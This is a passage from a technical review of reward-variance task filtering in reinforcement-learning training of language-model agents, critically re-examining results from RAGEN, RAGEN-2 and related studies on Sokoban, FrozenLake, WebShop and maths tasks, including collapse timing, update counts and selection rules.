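"Avoided" means only that no collapse appeared before the run ended. Runs on the symbolic tasks lasted at most 200 steps, so an agent that would have collapsed at step 210 would look the same as one that would never collapse. Late collapse is plausible, since one unfiltered Bandit run collapsed only around step 170.

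The paper mentions no repeated runs with different random seeds and gives no error bars for the sweep, so it is hard to tell how much of the 40-step delay is ordinary variation between runs. If the keep rate had no effect, three runs would still collapse in the predicted order one time in six. The collapse point without filtering is also slightly uncertain. It was step 100 in the sweep, but mean reward fell at step 90 in the FrozenLake run that the same team used to study warning signs.

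GRPO gained only modestly from the filter, and Wang and colleagues attribute its remaining instability to the lack of a critic. The filter may also have helped GRPO less because groups with equal rewards can disturb the model under PPO, through the critic's errors, but have almost no effect under GRPO. GRPO was also steadier than PPO on FrozenLake before filtering, so it had less room to improve.

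Wang and colleagues made 25 per cent the default for StarPO-S, partly because filtering also shortened training. They warn that such a low rate may not suit every task. They think it works for Sokoban and FrozenLake because the reasoning there is repetitive and the games are rare in the model's pretraining text, so similar rollouts can easily dominate a batch.

### Fewer updates could explain the delay

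The sweep changed the amount of training as well as the choice of tasks. Without the filter, each pass uses all 128 rollouts in four updates of 32. If the filter keeps 75 per cent, the remaining 96 rollouts are enough for only three updates. Wang and colleagues list fewer update steps among the filter's benefits.

Suppose collapse comes after a fixed number of updates, regardless of which tasks they use. The unfiltered run collapsed at step 100, after 400 updates. The table shows when the filtered runs would reach 400 updates.

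| Keep rate | Updates per step | Step at which the run reaches 400 updates | Reported collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 | 100 | Step 100 |
| 75% | 3 | 133 | Step 140 |
| 50% | 2 | 200 | None within the run |

The results of the sweep are almost exactly what this assumption predicts. The calculation depends on the trainer still using 32 rollouts per update when the filter was on. That is the paper's general setting, but the paper does not confirm it for these runs. If it did use 32, the filter delayed collapse measured in steps but hardly at all measured in updates, and updating less often could have produced much the same delay.

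The smaller benefit for GRPO counts somewhat against this explanation, because the filter cuts the number of updates equally under both algorithms. A run that dropped the same number of tasks at random would have been a better check, but the paper does not describe one. *RAGEN-2*, a later paper by the same team, compared keeping the groups with the highest reward variance to keeping those with the lowest. Keeping the low-variance groups gave much worse results on Sokoban. The choice of tasks therefore matters for success, but how much of the delay on FrozenLake came from that choice is unknown.

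### What else StarPO-S changed

*RAGEN* also compares the complete StarPO-S method with the original StarPO. StarPO-S collapsed later and reached higher success rates. This comparison does not isolate the filter's effect, because StarPO-S also removes the KL penalty and raises the upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28. The abstract also lists a critic as part of the method.

Wang and colleagues tested the KL change and the clipping change separately with PPO, and each improved peak success and delayed collapse, so the gains of the full method cannot be credited to filtering alone. Subtracting these two effects from the total would not reliably give the filter's share, because the effects may overlap. *RAGEN-2* attributes the harm from low-variance tasks partly to the KL penalty dominating their updates. If that is right, removing the penalty would also remove some of the harm that the filter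 is meant to prevent.

The keep-rate sweep is a better test of filtering because it is meant to vary only the filter. But the paper describes those runs as "under StarPO-S", so it is unclear whether all of them removed the KL penalty and widened the clipping range. If they did, the sweep measured what filtering adds to those two changes, and the effect with a KL penalty could be different.

### When filtering should help

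Wang and colleagues expect the filter to help most when most tasks are too easy or too hard for the agent. The agent's attempts at such tasks nearly all end the same way, so the updates may point in misleading directions. When outcomes already vary on most tasks, the filter has little to remove.

The results in their four environments fit this account. StarPO-S did better than StarPO on Bandit, Sokoban and FrozenLake, and its lead grew as the spread of rewards fell. On WebShop the spread stayed high throughout and the gain was small. They suggest checking the spread first to decide whether filtering is worthwhile, which takes almost no extra computation because the trainer already has the rewards.

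The pattern is weaker evidence for the explanation than it seems, because these experiments again tested the full method, not the filter alone. The gap would also have widened in the same way if a falling spread were only a symptom of collapse. WebShop also differed from the other environments in having a larger model and a shorter run. One of the paper's captions states that StarPO-S relieves collapse in all four environments, but the WebShop agents had not collapsed without it.

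### Stable training, low success

Avoiding collapse did not make these agents good at their tasks. Wang and colleagues compared StarPO-S with supervised training, in which the model learns to copy solved examples. A search program produced 1,000 solutions for training and another 100 for testing. The table shows success rates in per cent, and includes two large general models that had no training on either game.

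| Model | Sokoban | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with StarPO-S | 20.3 | 21.8 |
| Trained on solved examples | 74.6 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4o, untrained on the games | 27.7 | 26.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, untrained on the games | 19.5 | 23.8 |

On Sokoban, the supervised model solved more than three times as many puzzles as the reinforcement-learning agent. The comparison somewhat favors the supervised model, because a search program had already done the planning for it, while the agent had to discover solutions by itself.

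The differences between the FrozenLake results are too small to distinguish from chance. With 256 test maps and a success rate near 20 per cent, the margin of error is about five percentage points either way, and it is wider with 100 maps. A memorised route is also of little use when the ice diverts two moves out of three, which may be why the solved examples helped so little in FrozenLake.

Other design choices also had large effects on success. In a separate set of Sokoban runs, allowing the agent six actions per turn instead of one raised its success rate from 12.1 to 33.6 per cent. The filter may keep an agent from losing what it has learned, but it only selects from rollouts the agent produces, so it cannot supply a solution the agent never finds.

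### Tests by other teams

Several later studies bear on the filter, but few of them compare otherwise identical runs with and without it.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Ammanabrolu, 2025) compares many choices in agent training but not task filtering, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the result. (This is a different Wang from the one who led *RAGEN*.) It shows that PPO can work well without the filter. On a simple text adventure, a model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 15 to 88 per cent success with PPO, but only to 18 per cent with GRPO. On a harder version, PPO reached 59 per cent, while GRPO and two other algorithms ended at 2 per cent or less. Wang and Ammanabrolu call these low scores collapse, but the untrained model had solved only 1 per cent, so it had very little skill to lose.

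Their results also suggest that the KL change in StarPO-S may not be a good general rule. With other settings equal, raising the weight of the KL penalty from 0.001 to 0.01 increased the success rate after 30 epochs from 43 to 78 per cent, and the larger weights made the training curves steadier.

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2026) come closer to a replication in *TSR*. They used the filter with a keep rate of 25 per cent as the baseline for their own method, which searches over possible actions while it generates rollouts. The table gives success rates in per cent, with standard deviations over three runs of each setting.

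| Environment and model size | Before training | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 0.5 billion | 8.9 | 29.0 ± 1.7 |
| Sokoban, 3 billion | 16.0 | 43.7 ± 1.6 |
| FrozenLake, 0.5 billion | 6.4 | 19.7 ± 1.8 |
| FrozenLake, 3 billion | 12.7 | 48.7 ± 1.9 |
| WebShop, 3 billion | 3.0 | 70.3 ± 1.8 |

The gradients in the larger Sokoban runs showed no spikes, and entropy declined smoothly. So a second team, Djuhera and colleagues, got stable training from much the same recipe, with little variation between runs. But they also removed the KL penalty and widened the clipping range, and they had no runs without the filter, so their agents might have been just as stable without it.

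They nevertheless write that *RAGEN* shows filtering "can prevent mode collapse by maintaining a diverse training set". That goes beyond the evidence, because Wang and colleagues measured success and stability in these experiments but not the diversity of the retained tasks. The filter's immediate effect is to make the training set smaller.

The filtered agents also had room to improve. For the larger model on FrozenLake, generating four times as many ordinary rollouts per task raised success only from 48.7 to 49.8 per cent, while searching over actions raised it to 60.7 per cent with twice the rollout budget. One sample from WebShop shows a filtered agent clicking back and forth between product options without buying anything. Djuhera and colleagues chose this example to show the advantage of their method, so it can't be used to estimate how often such loops occur, but evidently they can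 still occur after training without gradient spikes.

Two studies report gains from related filters. *Selective Rollout* (2026) stops a group of attempts partway through if they are nearly identical. This saved computing time and modestly improved performance on new tasks. The paper attributes the improvement to larger effective updates at the same nominal learning rate, so a higher learning rate might have given some of the same benefit.

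The gain in *Tool-Aware Optimization with Entropy Guidance for Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) is much larger. A seven-billion-parameter model that solves maths problems with tools averaged 10.6 per cent on the AIME 2024 competition when trained without a filter and 29.2 per cent when trained with one. However, the filter removes rollouts with failed tool calls as well as those with no contrast in reward, so it is unclear which removal helped.

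The clearest comparison with an unfiltered run gave a partly negative result. *ARLArena* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested dynamic sampling, *DAPO*'s milder rule of replacing only the unanimous groups. The team, again separate from the one behind *RAGEN*, started from a four-billion-parameter model that had already learned from successful examples. They added the rule to GRPO and to GiGPO. GiGPO, developed by Feng and colleagues, also compares actions taken from the same situation. The table gives success rates in per cent.

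| Environment | GRPO | GRPO with filter | GiGPO | GiGPO with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 62.4 | 49.6 | 81.1 | 60.6 |
| WebShop | 57.7 | 46.2 | 56.6 | 76.8 |
| Sokoban | 83.9 | 82.4 | 82.7 | 86.2 |

Under GRPO, filtering lowered success by more than 11 points on ALFWorld and WebShop and made little difference on Sokoban. It helped on maths problems with tools, where the chance of solving an AIME 2024 problem in four attempts rose from 50.0 to 54.7 per cent. With GiGPO, filtering helped on WebShop and Sokoban but lowered success by about 20 points on ALFWorld.

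The proposed explanation is that filtering removes groups from which the agent could learn the output format. Early in training, many groups fail completely because of malformed output. GRPO can still learn from such a group because only the malformed attempts receive an extra penalty, but a filter based only on success discards it. *ARLArena* argues that GiGPO's finer comparisons make up for this loss, but that does not fit its own ALFWorld result. The model had also seen correctly formatted examples before reinforcement learning began, so format errors should have been less of a problem than for a model that had not.

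The filter in *RAGEN* might do less damage of this kind because it ranks groups by the spread of their rewards, not by success. A group of failures with different format penalties has a small spread, and the trainer would keep it if too few other groups had larger spreads. At a keep rate of 25 per cent, though, a few groups with mixed success would be enough to exclude it.

The size of the loss in *ARLArena* is uncertain too. The results table doesn't report variation between runs, and the paper's list of methods shows separate upper and lower clipping limits for the filtered version, so the clipping may have changed along with the filtering. The result was also very sensitive to one filter setting, apparently the number of times the trainer may try to draw replacement tasks. Raising it from two to three during tuning increased success on ALFWorld by 22 points.

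*ARLArena* recommends a training method called SAMPO, which combines dynamic sampling with GiGPO's advantage estimates and a clipping rule that treats each response as a whole. SAMPO reached 92.7 per cent on ALFWorld, the best result in the study. Filtering is evidently compatible with strong performance there, but the main comparison does not include SAMPO without the filter, so it cannot show whether the filter raised or lowered the score.

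## Larger experiments: which tasks to keep, and by what measure

In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues directly compared training with and without the filter in many more runs. Their main model was Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained for up to 400 iterations with 16 rollouts on each of eight tasks. They used the algorithms PPO, GRPO, DAPO and Dr. GRPO (a variant of GRPO that leaves out the division by the standard deviation). Other runs covered Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, a Llama model, and Qwen2.5-VL, which can take text or images as input.

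The main results cover four environments: Sokoban, FrozenLake with ice that rarely slips, MetaMathQA and Countdown. In MetaMathQA, the model answers maths problems, and in Countdown it combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. The setup allows one turn in each of these two, so the evidence about long episodes comes from Sokoban and FrozenLake. Wang and colleagues also describe WebShop, a search task (SearchQA) and a programming task (DeepCoder), but their results tables include none of the three. Their rewritten abstract for the ICML 2026 conference still lists web navigation and code execution among the areas with consistent gains.

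In the keep-rate sweep in *RAGEN*, filtering may have delayed collapse simply by reducing the number of updates. Wang and colleagues write that they now shrink the minibatch, the set of rollouts behind one update, in line with the filter, which addresses this weakness. If they shrink it in proportion to the rollouts that remain, filtered and unfiltered runs make the same number of updates per iteration.

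### Three ways to set the cut-off

All three of the paper's rules rank the tasks in a batch by reward variance and keep the highest-ranked ones, but they set the cutoff differently.

The main rule, called top-p, keeps the fewest tasks that together hold a given share of the batch's total variance. If *V*₍ⱼ₎ is the *j*-th largest variance among *P* tasks and ρ is the keep rate, the number of tasks kept is

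$$k^* = \min\Big\{k : \sum_{j=1}^{k} V_{(j)} \ge \rho \sum_{j=1}^{P} V_{(j)}\Big\}$$

If eight tasks have variances of 6, 4, 1, 0.2 and four zeros, the total is 11.2, and a keep rate of 0.9 requires the variances of the kept tasks to add up to at least 10.08. The first two tasks supply only 10, and the third brings the sum to 11, so the rule keeps three of the eight tasks.

The second rule, top-k, keeps a fixed fraction of the tasks, rounded down. The third, min-p, keeps every task whose variance is at least a given fraction of the largest variance. The table shows the result of applying each rule to the same eight tasks.

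| Rule | Setting | Variances kept | Tasks kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of total variance (top-p) | 0.9 | 6, 4, 1 | 3 |
| Share of total variance (top-p) | 0.5 | 6 | 1 |
| Fixed count (top-k) | 0.9 | 6, 4, 1, 0.2 and three zeros | 7 |
| Fixed count (top-k) | 0.5 | 6, 4, 1, 0.2 | 4 |
| Threshold (min-p) | 0.2 | 6, 4 | 2 |
| Threshold (min-p) | 0.05 | 6, 4, 1 | 3 |

A keep rate of 0.9 therefore sounds much milder than it is. An appendix to the paper describes it as keeping the top 90 per cent of groups, but in one set of Sokoban runs it kept an average of 3.2 tasks out of eight. It would keep all eight if they had the same variance.

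In general, the share rule removes tasks that are weak compared with the rest of the batch, so it offers little protection when the whole batch is weak. If every variance in the example were a thousand times smaller, the rule would still keep the same three tasks. Wang and colleagues prefer the rule partly because, in their view, it can reject a whole batch when most tasks carry little signal, but the formula does not do this. The software can also exclude groups with zero variance, which would leave nothing to train on if every group in the batch had zero variance.

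### Gains concentrated in Sokoban

The table gives each run's best success rate in per cent, first without the filter and then with it. The last column gives the average change in percentage points. The runs in the first four rows use Qwen2.5-3B.

| Run | Sokoban | FrozenLake | MetaMathQA | Countdown | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.9 → 28.9 | 67.0 → 77.9 | 92.6 → 93.2 | 97.9 → 97.9 | +6.9 |
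| DAPO | 16.2 → 21.3 | 66.8 → 68.9 | 90.8 → 93.6 | 95.7 → 97.3 | +2.9 |
| GRPO | 12.1 → 21.1 | 70.9 → 67.9 | 91.2 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.9 | +2.35 |
| Dr. GRPO | 12.1 → 11.7 | 23.2 → 23.8 | 91.2 → 92.6 | 96.5 → 97.9 | +0.8 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.3 → 26.2 | 19.5 → 19.5 | 10.0 → 9.8 | 23.0 → 22.3 | +5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.0 → 23.2 | 36.5 → 38.1 | 80.3 → 87.3 | 56.6 → 58.2 | +4.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.4 → 47.3 | 85.0 → 84.4 | 84.0 → 95.7 | 97.7 → 98.0 | +4.1 |
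| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 22.5 → 36.7 | 83.6 → 85.9 | 91.2 → 91.6 | 96.3 → 95.7 | +4.1 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 24.4 → 43.2 | 84.6 → 84.4 | 86.1 → 89.8 | 99.2 → 98.0 | +5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, text | 53.0 → 59.0 | 16.0 → 69.5 | – | – | +29.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, images | 65.0 → 77.0 | 19.5 → 79.0 | – | – | +35.8 |

The GRPO average differs from the paper's +3.7 because the four changes in that row average only +2.35. In *RAGEN-v2*, an earlier draft of the paper, Wang, Gui and colleagues gave the FrozenLake change as +2.3 instead of −3.0, and with that figure the average does come to +3.7. They evidently corrected the FrozenLake figure without updating the average.

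Without filtering, PPO's average success rate was 67.6 per cent, and the filter raised it by 6.9 points. Across the table, success rose in 30 comparisons, stayed level in two and fell in eight. Wang and colleagues say that filtering improves the average in every row, and this remains true after the correction.

In the nine rows that cover all four environments, about two-thirds of the filter's total gain came from Sokoban. The filter added an average of 10.7 points on Sokoban, 3.2 on MetaMathQA, 1.5 on FrozenLake and 0.5 on Countdown. Countdown had little room for improvement in most rows, because the unfiltered agents already solved more than 95 per cent of the problems, but FrozenLake gained little despite having plenty of room to improve.

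Many of the smaller changes could be chance. With 512 test problems, the difference between two runs has a margin of error of about four percentage points when success is near 12 per cent, and between five and six points when it is near 70 per cent. All eight losses and most of the gains outside Sokoban fall within these margins. Among the nine text-only rows, the clear exceptions are FrozenLake with PPO and MetaMathQA with the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models. The true uncertainty is larger, because these margins cover only the choice of test problems. Wang and colleagues report no error bars and no repeated runs with different random seeds.

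The gains above 50 points on FrozenLake with Qwen2.5-VL probably reflect failed baselines. Without the filter, that model reached 16.0 per cent from text and 19.5 from images, whereas the text-only model of the same size reached 67.0. With the filter, it reached 69.5 and 79.0. The filter may well have kept those two runs from failing, but one run per condition is weak evidence of the size of a typical gain.

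### What the four algorithms suggest about the cause

Without the filter, GRPO and Dr. GRPO both scored 12.1 per cent on Sokoban. The filter raised GRPO's score by 9.0 points and lowered Dr. GRPO's by 0.4.

GRPO's division enlarges trivial reward differences in low-variance groups, whereas Dr. GRPO leaves them small, so a filter has much less to remove. If the main harm came from the KL penalty and the entropy bonus, as the paper argues, Dr. GRPO should have needed the filter at least as much, because its reward-driven updates on those groups are even weaker. The contrast therefore hints that enlarged trivial differences are the problem under GRPO, though there was only one run per condition.

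That explanation can't account for PPO's gain, which was the largest, because PPO does not divide by a group's standard deviation. The critic's errors remain a plausible source of harm in PPO.

DAPO already drops unanimous groups through dynamic sampling, so its 2.9-point gain reflects only what a stricter filter adds to a mild one. The mild filter alone brought no visible benefit over the four environments, where DAPO averaged 67.4 per cent, against 67.5 for GRPO and 67.6 for PPO.

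### Peak scores do not measure delay

Every figure in the main table is the highest validation success rate a run reached. An agent that climbed to 29 per cent and then collapsed would score the same as one that stayed at 29 per cent until the end. The table therefore shows that filtered agents often became better at Sokoban, but not whether they collapsed later.

Delaying collapse could raise the peak indirectly by giving an agent more time to improve. The early-stopping rules also distort the peak slightly, because a run that ends early has fewer evaluations from which to take a maximum. Wang and colleagues end a run if validation success stays below 1 per cent for five evaluations in a row, or if reward variance stays below a tenth of its initial level for five iterations. With this test set, if an agent's true success rate stayed near 12 per cent, the best of 40 evaluations would average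 about one point higher than the best of ten, which is too little to explain the larger Sokoban gains.

The variance rule can also end a healthy run. An agent that starts out solving every FrozenLake map half the time has a reward variance of 0.25. If it learns to solve every map 97.5 per cent of the time, the variance falls to 0.024, just under a tenth of the starting value. An early stop is therefore poor evidence of collapse, even though the paper calls the condition "reward-variance collapse".

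### The same comparison with four different results

Filtered and unfiltered Sokoban runs with Qwen2.5-3B appear in four places in the paper. All apparently use eight tasks, 16 rollouts per task and a keep rate of 0.9, but the scores differ considerably.

| Where the comparison appears | Unfiltered | Filtered | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main results | 12.9% | 28.9% | 16.0 |
| Test of task and rollout selection | 12.9% | 23.6% | 10.7 |
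| Test of different batch layouts | 15.6% | 23.6% | 8.0 |
| Comparison of filtering measures | 17% | 38% | about 20 |

Wang and colleagues do not explain the differences. Some settings may have changed between experiments, or training may vary this much from run to run. Either way, the filtered scores span more than 14 points, more than the filter's effect in most cells of the main table.

The evidence that filtering improves Sokoban scores is stronger than the evidence for the size of the improvement. Every filtered score is higher than every unfiltered one. Some scores appear more than once and may come from the same runs, so counting each once leaves three on each side. If filtering had no effect, three filtered runs would all beat three unfiltered ones one time in 20. This result and the gains in other Sokoban rows make a real improvement on Sokoban likely, and eight points is a safer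 estimate of its size than 16.

### Training on one quarter of the tasks at a time

To test whether reward variance itself matters, Wang and colleagues ranked the eight tasks in each Sokoban batch by reward variance and divided them into quarters. They then trained four agents, each of which updated on only the two tasks in its quarter. The earlier draft did not include this test.

| Tasks used for updates | Reported variance | Best success | Mutual-information score |
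|---|---|---|---|
| Highest quarter | 4.4–5.6 | 21.1% | 0.95 |
| Second quarter | 1.5–4.2 | 19.5% | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 0.0–0.2 | 10.7% | 0.81 |
| Lowest quarter | 0.0–0.1 | 11.0% | 0.73 |

The paper reports that both measures decline steadily from the highest quarter to the lowest, but only mutual information does. The lowest quarter's success rate was 0.3 points higher than the third's. This difference hardly matters, because it amounts to one or two puzzles out of 512 and the two quarters had nearly the same variance to begin with. The 1.6-point gap between the upper two quarters is also within the margin of error. The success results are better described as one large step, because tasks with clearly mixed rewards took an agent to about 20 per cent and tasks with almost no spread in reward left it at about 11.

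The reported variances appear to be standard deviations. A solved Sokoban puzzle earns about 11 points more than a failed one, so a single success among 16 rollouts already gives a variance above 7. If the figures were variances, even the highest quarter would contain no successes. As standard deviations, 4.4 to 5.6 fits groups in which roughly a fifth to a half of the rollouts succeed. Ranking by standard deviation gives the same order as ranking by variance. But if the filter also adds up standard deviations to reach its 90 per cent share, it keeps more tasks than the published formula would, because squaring gives the largest spreads a greater share of the total.

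The test is strong evidence that agents learn more from tasks with mixed outcomes. The other tasks also seem to have reduced the agent's success. An agent trained on all the tasks, including the highest-variance quarter, peaked at 12.9 to 17 per cent, compared with 21.1 per cent for training on that quarter alone. The gap is modest, however, and agents trained solely on low-variance tasks did only slightly worse than the weaker unfiltered runs. The tables do not give the untrained model's success rate, so the 11 per cent from the lowest-variance quarter could be a loss, a small gain or no change. Wang and colleagues consider the causal chain from reward variance to reasoning complete, but that would require clear harm from the lowest-variance quarter.

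### Dropping tasks or dropping rollouts

Filtering by task changes which puzzles the agent trains on, and the gain might come from that change rather than from a cleaner signal. Wang and colleagues therefore built an alternative that keeps all eight tasks but uses only the rollouts with the highest and lowest rewards in each.

| Method | Tasks kept | Rollouts kept | Success | Mutual-information score |
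|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 8 | 128 | 12.9% | 0.83 |
| Choosing tasks | 3.2 on average | 50.6 on average | 23.6% | 1.80 |
| Choosing rollouts | 8 | 64 | 16.8% | 0.20 |

(The score here is a different version of the measure from the one in the quartile test, since it can exceed 1. The text says that the method keeps the top eight and bottom eight rollouts, which would be all 16. The total of 64 implies four of each.)

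Choosing tasks worked better by almost seven points. The paper's explanation is that when a task has little natural variance, its rollouts don't differ in useful ways, so picking the extreme ones exaggerates noise. This is reasonable for Sokoban, where the best and worst of 16 failures may differ only in how many moves they wasted.

The mutual-information column fits the paper's account less well. Choosing rollouts raised success by 3.9 points, while the mutual-information score fell from 0.83 to 0.20. If detached reasoning were limiting these agents, success should have fallen too. The margin of error on the gain is about four points, so success may not have risen, but it did not drop in line with the score.

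The comparison also lacks the simplest control, keeping about three of the eight tasks at random. Choosing rollouts kept more data than choosing tasks (64 rollouts versus about 51) and covered more puzzles. The two methods therefore differ in the amount and variety of training data as well as in the quality of the signal.

### More tasks instead of a filter

Another set of Sokoban runs divides a fixed total of 128 rollouts among different numbers of tasks. The results cover success and time per training step, with and without the filter.

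| Tasks × rollouts per task | Unfiltered | Filtered | Step time, unfiltered | Step time, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 1 | 23.6% | – | 89.8 s | – |
| 64 × 2 | 18.8% | 27.3% | 91.8 s | 64.9 s |
| 32 × 4 | 24.2% | 27.4% | 89.8 s | 52.6 s |
| 8 × 16 | 15.6% | 23.6% | 89.2 s | 65.9 s |

The filter needs at least two rollouts per task to measure spread, so the first row has no filtered version. PPO can still train on single rollouts because it has a critic.

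Without any filter, going from eight tasks to 32 raised success from 15.6 to 24.2 per cent, slightly more than the filter achieved with eight tasks. Some of the filter's benefit in the usual layout may therefore come from compensating for how few puzzles that layout uses in each update. At 32 tasks the filter added only 3.2 points, which is within the margin of error. The unfiltered score for 64 tasks is lower than those on either side of it for no obvious reason, which is another sign that single runs can be off by several points.

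The time saving is less doubtful. The filter shortened each step by 26 to 41 per cent because the trainer computed updates from fewer rollouts. Even if the agent trained with the filter had only matched the unfiltered one, it would have taken less time to train.

### Filtering by other measures

Wang and colleagues also ranked Sokoban tasks by quantities other than reward variance, and tried several settings of each rule. All runs use Qwen2.5-3B. They call a run "stable" if its validation success never falls below 1%.

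| Tasks selected by | Setting | Best success | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | – | 17% | No |
| Reward variance, share of total | 0.9 | 38% | Yes |
| Reward variance, share of total | 0.5 | 29% | Yes |
| Reward variance, threshold | 0.05 | 42% | Yes |
| Reward variance, threshold | 0.2 | 45% | Yes |
| Reward variance, fixed count | Highest half | 44% | Yes |
| Reward variance, fixed count | Highest quarter | 22% | Yes |
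| Reward variance, fixed count | Lowest half | 29% | Yes |
| Total reward | As for 0.9 share | 24% | No |
| Entropy | As for 0.9 share | 20% | No |
| Variance of entropy | As for 0.9 share | 23% | No |
| Length of output | As for 0.9 share | 16% | No |

Every filter that used reward variance avoided collapse, and all four alternatives failed. At first sight, this is the paper's best evidence that reward variance is the right measure.

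The alternative measures may hardly have filtered anything, though. Wang and colleagues say that they held the selection scheme fixed, and their results for reward variance here are identical to those for the 0.9 share rule, so the other measures presumably used that rule too. The rule drops many tasks only when a few tasks hold most of the total. In Sokoban, reward variance is concentrated in this way, but length is not. If outputs for eight puzzles averaged 110, 107, 104, 101, 99, 96, 93 and 90 tokens, the seven longest would hold 710 of the 800 tokens, less than 90 per cent, and the rule would keep all eight. Filtering by length would then be the same as not filtering, and its results (16 per cent and unstable) are almost the same as those of the unfiltered run. Filtering by entropy may have the same problem. Total reward and the variance of entropy are probably spread less evenly across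 tasks, so those two comparisons may be fairer.

The run on the lowest-variance half is harder still to reconcile with the paper's account. If groups with little reward variance cause collapse, an agent trained only on them should collapse soonest. Yet this agent's success rate never fell below 1 per cent, and it peaked at 29 per cent, well above the unfiltered run's 17. At that peak, its entropy was 5.31, against 1.47 for the highest-variance half, and its retrieval accuracy was 47 per cent, against 89. So its reasoning was more random and less tied to the puzzle, as the theory predicts, even though its success rate was higher than without filtering.

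It is also hard to reconcile with the quartile test, in which the two quarters that make up the lowest half gave 10.7 and 11.0 per cent when used separately. The highest quarter gave 21 or 22 per cent in the two experiments, and the highest half gave 44. At both ends of the ranking, doubling the number of tasks roughly doubled the success rate or more than doubled it. The amount of data left after filtering evidently matters about as much as its variance, and keeping only 25 per cent of the tasks, the default in *RAGEN*, looks too strict for this model on Sokoban.

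All three runs that kept a fixed half or quarter of the tasks were stable, whether they kept the top or the bottom of the ranking. Leaving out a large part of each batch may therefore be enough to prevent collapse within the length of these runs, while reward variance may determine how much the agent learns. The paper does not report a run that dropped half the tasks at random, which would test this directly.

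The table also does not support preferring the share rule. That rule beats a fixed count in all four environments in the paper's training curves, but in the table, keeping the highest half reached 44 per cent, while the share rule at 0.9 reached 38 per cent. Both threshold settings also did better than the share rule. Each setting was run only once, so the ranking is uncertain, and none is clearly the best.

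The definition of stability is also crude. An agent that fell from 45 per cent to 2 per cent would count as stable, while one that dipped to 0.9 per cent in a single evaluation and recovered would count as collapsed. Because the label records only whether an agent collapsed, not when, these results would look the same whether the filter postponed collapse by 50 iterations or by 300.

### What the run notes add

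The alternative reading also depends on how many updates each run made. RAGEN's *DeepCoder Experiment Runs*, a set of notes in a copy of the project's code, lists the settings for three programming runs. Each run trains Qwen2.5-Coder-7B with GRPO for 200 steps, using 16 tasks and eight rollouts per task. One run keeps all the tasks, one uses the share rule at 0.9, and one keeps the highest quarter.

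All three have a minibatch size of 32, which allows four updates per step with the full batch of 128 rollouts but only one with the highest quarter, which has 32. Filtering in these runs therefore again changes the number of updates as well as the choice of tasks, unless the code shrinks the minibatch automatically, as the paper's description suggests it should. The notes list one run per condition and no seeds.

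The notes also specify that the baseline run, with a keep rate of 1.0, retains tasks with zero variance, so it is unfiltered. Under the published formula, even that rate would drop all of these tasks, because the others already account for all of the total variance. The 0.9 run explicitly excludes zero-variance tasks. The KL penalty is off in all three runs, so the filter has less harm to prevent than the paper's theory assumes. Any benefit would have to come mainly from dropping groups whose rewards differ only a little.

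## What filtering does to the mix of training tasks

A reward-variance filter reduces the number of tasks used in each update. It may also make those tasks less varied, depending on whether variety means differences in difficulty (how often the agent solves a task), in subject (such as maths or video), or in the strategies needed to solve them.

The filter selects tasks by difficulty, because the spread of pass-or-fail rewards depends only on the success rate. It changes the mix of subjects and strategies only where they correlate with difficulty. The effects of filtering on difficulty and subject have been measured, but the filtering studies did not count the strategies that the retained tasks required.

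### How many tasks survive

In *RAGEN-2*, the Sokoban run that kept an average of 3.2 puzzles out of eight must have based many of its updates on three puzzles or fewer. Wang and colleagues also report that the share of tasks kept fell during training, as more puzzles gave nearly the same reward on every attempt. They consider this an advantage over a fixed quota, because the filter gets stricter as informative tasks become scarce. But the last updates then use the fewest puzzles, when the agent's behavior may already have become less varied. They list as a limitation that aggressive filtering may reduce exploration.

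A filtered run can still cover many different puzzles, even though each update uses only a few. At 3.2 puzzles per step, a run of 400 steps uses about 1,280 puzzles, compared with 3,200 without the filter. If the trainer draws new layouts every time, the agent still learns from more than a thousand of them. A small pool carries a greater risk of narrow training, because the same few tasks could pass the filter repeatedly. *RAGEN-2* reports the number of puzzles kept, but not how often the same ones returned or how similar they were.

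Wang and colleagues argue that the filter's benefit does not come from a biased mix of tasks, because choosing rollouts within every task also helped. This result supports only part of their claim. Choosing among tasks raised success nearly three times as much, so most of the gain appeared only when the mix of tasks changed.

Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) give more detailed survival figures for single-turn maths in *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GRPO, using 256 problems per step and eight attempts at each problem. They dropped each group of eight attempts if the answers were all right or all wrong. The table shows the average share of groups of each type over the first 200 steps.

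| Model size | All wrong | Mixed (kept) | All right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 61.5% | 33.8% | 4.8% |
| 1.7 billion | 47.4% | 44.0% | 8.6% |
| 4 billion | 30.1% | 48.8% | 21.1% |

The trainer discarded two-thirds of the smallest model's answers. It kept a larger share of the larger models' answers, but this trend cannot continue indefinitely, because a model that solved every problem would produce no groups containing both correct and incorrect answers.

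### Which difficulties drop out

Yoo and colleagues also tested the models on 5,000 training problems before training began. The four-billion-parameter model got mixed results on 50.5 per cent of them, failed all eight attempts on 49.5 per cent, and got all eight right on none. During training, the mixed share was almost the same, but in about two-fifths of the discarded groups, every attempt was now correct. The filter thus removed only problems that were too hard at the start and also removed many easy ones later, so the problems it keeps can change a lot even when the share it keeps is steady.

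For the smallest model, the mixed share was 25.7 per cent before training and averaged 33.8 per cent during training. Training made more problems informative, so the decline reported in *RAGEN-2* does not happen in every case.

Dropping only unanimous groups preserves a wide range of difficulty, since it keeps every problem solved one to seven times in eight attempts. Ranking by variance keeps a narrower range. The next table applies two settings from the earlier experiments to the four-billion-parameter model's results before training, treating all 5,000 problems as one large batch. The settings are the 25 per cent keep rate from *RAGEN* and *RAGEN-2*'s rule of keeping 90 per cent of the total variance.

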